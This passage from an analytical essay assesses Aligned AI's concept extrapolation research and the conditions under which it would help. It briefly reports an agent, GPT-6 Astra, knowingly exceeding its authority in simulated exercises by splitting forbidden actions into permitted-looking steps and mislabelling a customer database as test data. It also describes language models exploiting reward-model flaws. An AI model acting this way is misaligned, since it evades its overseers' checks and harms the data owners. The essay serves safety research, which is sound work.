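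This is a reasonable defence of the experiments, but physicists could work out what their imaginary cases implied for real ones, and Armstrong doesn't yet have a theory that does this for values. When someone asked how he would know he had solved the problem, he compared it to planning a Moon landing in 1968. NASA couldn't rehearse the whole mission, but it had solved many of the related problems and understood the physics that connected them. The published experiments are a long way from the evidence he wanted for value extrapolation, which included an AI that could run a school from a list of moral principles, strong theoretical arguments about extreme situations, and determined but unsuccessful attempts to break the method.

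His reply also doesn't deal with false confidence. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, reported the company's CoinRun result under a headline that called it a claimed breakthrough in AI safety, but added that the result still had to hold up in real-world testing.

### What the company has produced

When Kahn's article appeared, Aligned AI had recently raised $730,000 from early investors, who valued it at $24 million. Gorman hoped that ACE would help robots handle unfamiliar objects and work safely near people, and help websites moderate content. Armstrong said the CoinRun method had also made good progress with half of its 50 examples. He said the company wanted its systems to eventually find the right goal the first time they encounter something new.

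Aligned AI has also worked on more immediate problems. In a press release published by Silicon Canals, *Aligned AI’s breakthrough enables AI systems to “think” in human-like concepts*, the company says that in 2022 it released the first open-source program for checking prompts to prevent ChatGPT jailbreaks (attempts to get round a chatbot's restrictions). It won a CogX prize in 2023 for EquitAI, which makes language models produce text without gender bias, and faAIr, which measures such bias. EnSpire Oxford's *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI* lists ACE, EquitAI and another method, ClassifAI, as sources of patents and products.

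These tools may well be useful, but a product that reduces gender bias doesn't show that a system can extend an unfamiliar goal. In their 2025 paper, Daniels and colleagues still described the patent on ACE as pending. By late 2026 there was little public evidence that other companies used ACE widely, or that its use had influenced how anyone trained a more capable system. The company has so far contributed more through its research than through the distribution Gorman wanted.

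Armstrong warned in 2022 that rapid AI progress could produce a superintelligence before the work on concept extrapolation was ready, and that the work would become harder if the leading algorithms became less interpretable.

### When the method should help

The experiments and objections so far suggest that concept extrapolation is most useful under five conditions:

- The system keeps its goal separate from its policy, so correcting the goal changes what the system does.
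- Developers have data from the new situation, including cases on which the candidates disagree.
- The intended reading is among the candidates.
- Waiting for an answer costs little.
- Nothing is searching for inputs that fool every candidate.

A system can meet a condition during development and fail it in use. Kahn gives the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 as she crossed the road outside a crosswalk. He says the car's training data showed pedestrians only in crosswalks, so its software learned to identify crosswalks instead of people. The car couldn't wait for a person to explain what "pedestrian" meant, let alone collect 50 examples. But its developers could have collected pictures of people crossing elsewhere, looked for candidates that disagreed about them, and corrected the software before putting the car on the road.

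The condition about separate goals helps explain why Byrnes finds the concept useful even though he doubts much of Armstrong's programme. He studies possible AI systems in which one part proposes plans and another, a learned value function, estimates how good each plan is. Suppose the value function for the chemical plant's AI has learned to give low scores to plans that involve toxic emissions. When the AI discovers mixtures that only partly resemble the toxic compounds it knows, the value function still has to score plans that would emit them, so it will extend the old concept whether or not anyone has decided how it should.

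In a system like this, concept extrapolation happens inside the AI every time it learns a new way to divide up the world. Developers can also intervene at a definite place, the score, because changing it changes which plans the AI prefers. Byrnes counts concept extrapolation and the related idea of goal misgeneralisation among the few alignment concepts he often uses, but that doesn't commit him to the view that Aligned AI's methods solve the problem. The planner might still find plans that the value function overrates.

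The table applies the conditions to four possible uses.

| Condition | Chest X-rays | Reward models | Agents' authority | Long-run human values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal separate from policy | Yes, the chosen classifier does the job itself | Yes during training, usually not afterwards | Only if developers add a separate check | Depends on the design |
| Data from the new situation | Yes | Yes, from the current policy's answers | Some, but few dangerous cases | Very little |
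| Intended reading among candidates | Probably | Often | Often | Uncertain, and people may not have settled on one |
| Cheap to wait | Yes in development, less so in an emergency | Yes | Depends on how often the agent asks | Only if nothing urgent depends on it |
| No search for errors | Yes | No | No, if overstepping helps finish the task | No, if a powerful AI plans towards the goal |
| Likely benefit | Real, but small so far | Potentially the largest | Good for honest misreadings | Small at present |

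### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Soares's medical example meets the conditions best. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 chest X-rays show a collapsed lung, and 80 of those patients already have a drain. Another 30 patients still have a drain although the lung has reinflated. A classifier that detects drains would find 80% of the collapsed lungs, which might look respectable, but it would miss all 20 untreated ones.

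A classifier that detects the collapse itself would classify 50 of the scans differently: the 20 untreated lungs and the 30 that have reinflated. A radiologist could choose between the two classifiers by reading a few of those 50, without labelling the other 950. Radiologists already understand the difference, they have time to check while the classifier is in development, and nobody is designing X-rays to fool the classifier.

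Developers who already suspect that drains are the problem have simpler options. They can use medical records to find untreated patients, label some of those patients' scans and give them more weight in training. The generation step is most useful when nobody suspects the misleading feature, because the scans on which the classifiers disagree may reveal it.

DivDis has so far helped only slightly with patients who had no drain. Real X-rays also differ in many ways unrelated to drains, such as the type of scanner, and two classifiers could end up disagreeing about one of those. In the invented hospital, the two useful classifiers disagree on 5% of scans, half the lowest rate at which Daniels and colleagues tested ACE. Even in this favourable case, a hospital would need evidence from its own scans before relying on the method.

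### Reward models for language models

Reward models have a serious alignment problem and meet several of the conditions that concept extrapolation needs. Developers train a reward model on people's judgements of answers, then use its scores to train a language model. If the answers people preferred were usually longer and more confident as well as more accurate, the reward model might learn to score length or confidence instead of accuracy. The language model would then learn to write long, confident answers whether or not they were true.

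Developers can sample new answers from the language model throughout training, so they always have unlabelled data from the situation they care about. They can also pause training to have people judge the answers that several reward models disagree about. Repeating this as the language model changes would come closer to Armstrong's plan for updating a goal than any experiment on a fixed set of photographs.

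The intended reading is also easier to find for models trained on human text than it was for systems that learned only by trial and error. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who says that such training now produces a model that "understands human values fairly innately". This makes it easier to generate candidate readings, but it also gives developers an alternative. Anthropic, for example, guides Claude with written principles, which rely on the model already understanding words such as "helpful" and "harmless". Generating candidates is most useful where the words of the principles are ambiguous, or where people have rewarded something they weren't meant to encourage.

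Training pushes the language model towards any answer the reward model overrates. Using an ensemble, which is a set of separately trained models, helps only with mistakes that the models don't share. Suppose each of five reward models overrates 10% of bad answers. If their mistakes are independent, all five will overrate only one bad answer in 100,000. But if 2% of bad answers exploit a flaw that all five share, they will all overrate about one in 50. A language model that tried 100 different bad answers would then have about an 87% chance of finding at least one that all five overrate, compared with 0.1% if the mistakes were independent. Taking the lowest of the five scores wouldn't help, because they would all be too high.

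Separately trained models can easily share a mistake. When Lee et al. trained two ordinary models on photographs of birds, both relied on the background, whereas DivDis produced one that relied mostly on the bird. Training reward models to disagree could therefore expose some of the flaws that an ordinary ensemble would miss. Daniels and colleagues suggest using the whole set of classifiers to estimate uncertainty instead of picking one. ACE's good results on tampered measurements are encouraging, although no language model was learning to get past those classifiers. Results on preference data also don't always carry over to real training, as Wen and colleagues found when they tried one of their AI agents' methods with Anthropic's training systems.

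NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* describes another project from 2026. Sampura Research, a new nonprofit, has raised $6.5 million to build a "judge" that combines AI and people. The AI part might request human input when it is uncertain. The founders plan a leaderboard that compares their judge with AI-only judges and with human reviewers, to find out where human input is most valuable.

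A judge of this kind would have trouble with shared flaws, because it would be confident in its wrong verdicts on answers that exploit them. Suppose it reviews 10,000 answers, of which 200 exploit such a flaw, and sends people the 500 it is least confident about. Those 500 might include none of the 200. If people checked 500 answers chosen at random, they would see about ten of the 200. Developers would probably do best to divide people's time between uncertain answers and random ones, and to use what the random checks reveal as new training data.

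### Agents deciding what they are authorised to do

An AI agent often has to decide whether a permission covers something its user didn't mention. Suppose a company tells an agent to delete old test data, and the agent finds a copy of a customer database in a folder marked "test". The instruction could cover everything in test folders or only data created for testing. Both readings fit all the deletions the company has approved so far.

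Developers could put a check between the agent and its tools that compares several readings of the instruction and stops any action that some readings allow and others rule out. This would separate the goal from the policy in practice, because the agent couldn't act on its own reading alone. A company's records would supply unlabelled examples, although ordinary records contain few of the dangerous cases that matter most.

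The amount of human review needed depends on how often the readings disagree. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the readings disagree on 2% of them, someone has to answer 20 questions, which takes less than two hours at five minutes each. If they disagree on 20%, the questions would take nearly 17 hours. People would probably start approving actions without thinking, and the check could then provide very little protection.

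Users could also let the agent act without asking unless an action is irreversible. Most deletions are harmless if the company can restore the data, so the agent could go ahead with those. This relies on the agent, or the check, applying "irreversible" correctly in new situations, but that concept is narrower than everything the company wants.

The check would help less with agents that knowingly exceed their authority, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did in simulated exercises. Such an agent might divide a forbidden action into steps that each look permitted, or describe the customer database as test data. The check should therefore examine the files themselves and the combined effect of several actions, and the agent shouldn't be able to change the check. Even then, an agent trained to complete as many tasks as possible might learn which actions the check fails to stop.

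### Long-run human values

Armstrong cares most about using concept extrapolation to decide what the future should look like, but this use meets the fewest conditions. A questioner in his 2022 Q&A imagined people who show an AI rooms containing only a chessboard and train it by telling it which rooms they prefer. The AI learns their preferences perfectly and then leaves the room. Outside, people have too much to review, don't understand the AI's new concepts, and still believe they taught it everything morally important.

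Armstrong replied that an AI aware of how fragile human values are would behave much more cautiously, which would change how it extends them. The questioner asked what this caution would consist of. If the AI acts on the values it knows, it may damage others it hasn't learned. If it waits, it may wait forever, since there could always be another missing value.

Waiting can still be the right choice when it keeps options open. An AI that is asked to redesign human society could leave society alone and help cure diseases in the meantime. But waiting is harmful if people are dying and the AI could save them only by making a change they haven't learned to judge, such as copying human minds into software.

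It is also unclear which values an AI should extend. Another questioner suggested that some values exist only because people had to cope with scarcity or abuse, and that AI might make them permanent. Armstrong answered that a value can be worth keeping even if it began as a practical necessity. Hospitality, for example, made trade possible in societies with little trust, and people came to value it for its own sake. The questioner proposed letting people experience the alternatives and then choose. That might produce better answers, but people would still be choosing with values their circumstances had shaped.

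Concept extrapolation could help here by showing people how much reasonable extensions of their values differ. Labels from a few people couldn't settle which extension an AI should follow. The experiments so far can't measure progress on this problem because they score classifiers against answers researchers already have.

### What the effort costs

Bensinger thought moving resources from AGI alignment to image classifiers would be wasteful. So far, little money is involved. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that an international programme led by Britain's AI Security Institute has £27 million for about 60 alignment projects, an average of £450,000 each. The $730,000 that Aligned AI raised in 2023 would pay for one or two projects of that size.

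Some of this money and effort might not otherwise have gone to alignment. Investors may have backed the company because they expected its products to sell. Gorman also hoped to attract talented people who would otherwise take well-paid jobs elsewhere and donate part of their earnings. Alignment research loses more if the company employs researchers who would otherwise have worked on controlling what an AI pursues. When the company was founded, one researcher who liked its general approach worried that immediate commercial problems would distract the team and slow its progress on problems specific to AGI.

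Armstrong said that better value extrapolation would make interpretability and low-impact AI easier, and that progress in interpretability would help value extrapolation. He concluded that solving 10% of AI safety this way would produce more than 10% of the benefit. This is plausible for interpretability, since people can learn something from the examples on which two candidates disagree, but he gave no measurements to support the figure.

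Soares wanted many more people to try very different approaches to the central problem. He said that if 200 people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated plans, he might start to think the odds were good, even if he doubted each plan. He summarised his actual forecast as "death by problem not assailed". On this view, a small team working on concept extrapolation does little harm, but it would be a mistake for much of the field to join it.

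Soares had criticised one researcher's work on truthful AI. That researcher disagreed that everyone should work directly on the central problem. He found it hard to see clearly, and thought people who attacked it too early might produce work that missed the point. He preferred to study related questions and return to it from time to time. The same argument supports some work on narrow systems, provided researchers do go back and ask whether that work has helped.

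The next experiment most worth funding probably involves reward models. Researchers could deliberately give several reward models the same flaw, train a language model against them, and see whether a generation step exposes the flaw before the language model learns to exploit it. They should make cases that reveal the flaw much rarer than one in ten, and give a second team the same number of human labels to use for random checks. If the random checks found the flaw just as quickly, there would be little reason to move more researchers to concept extrapolation for this purpose.
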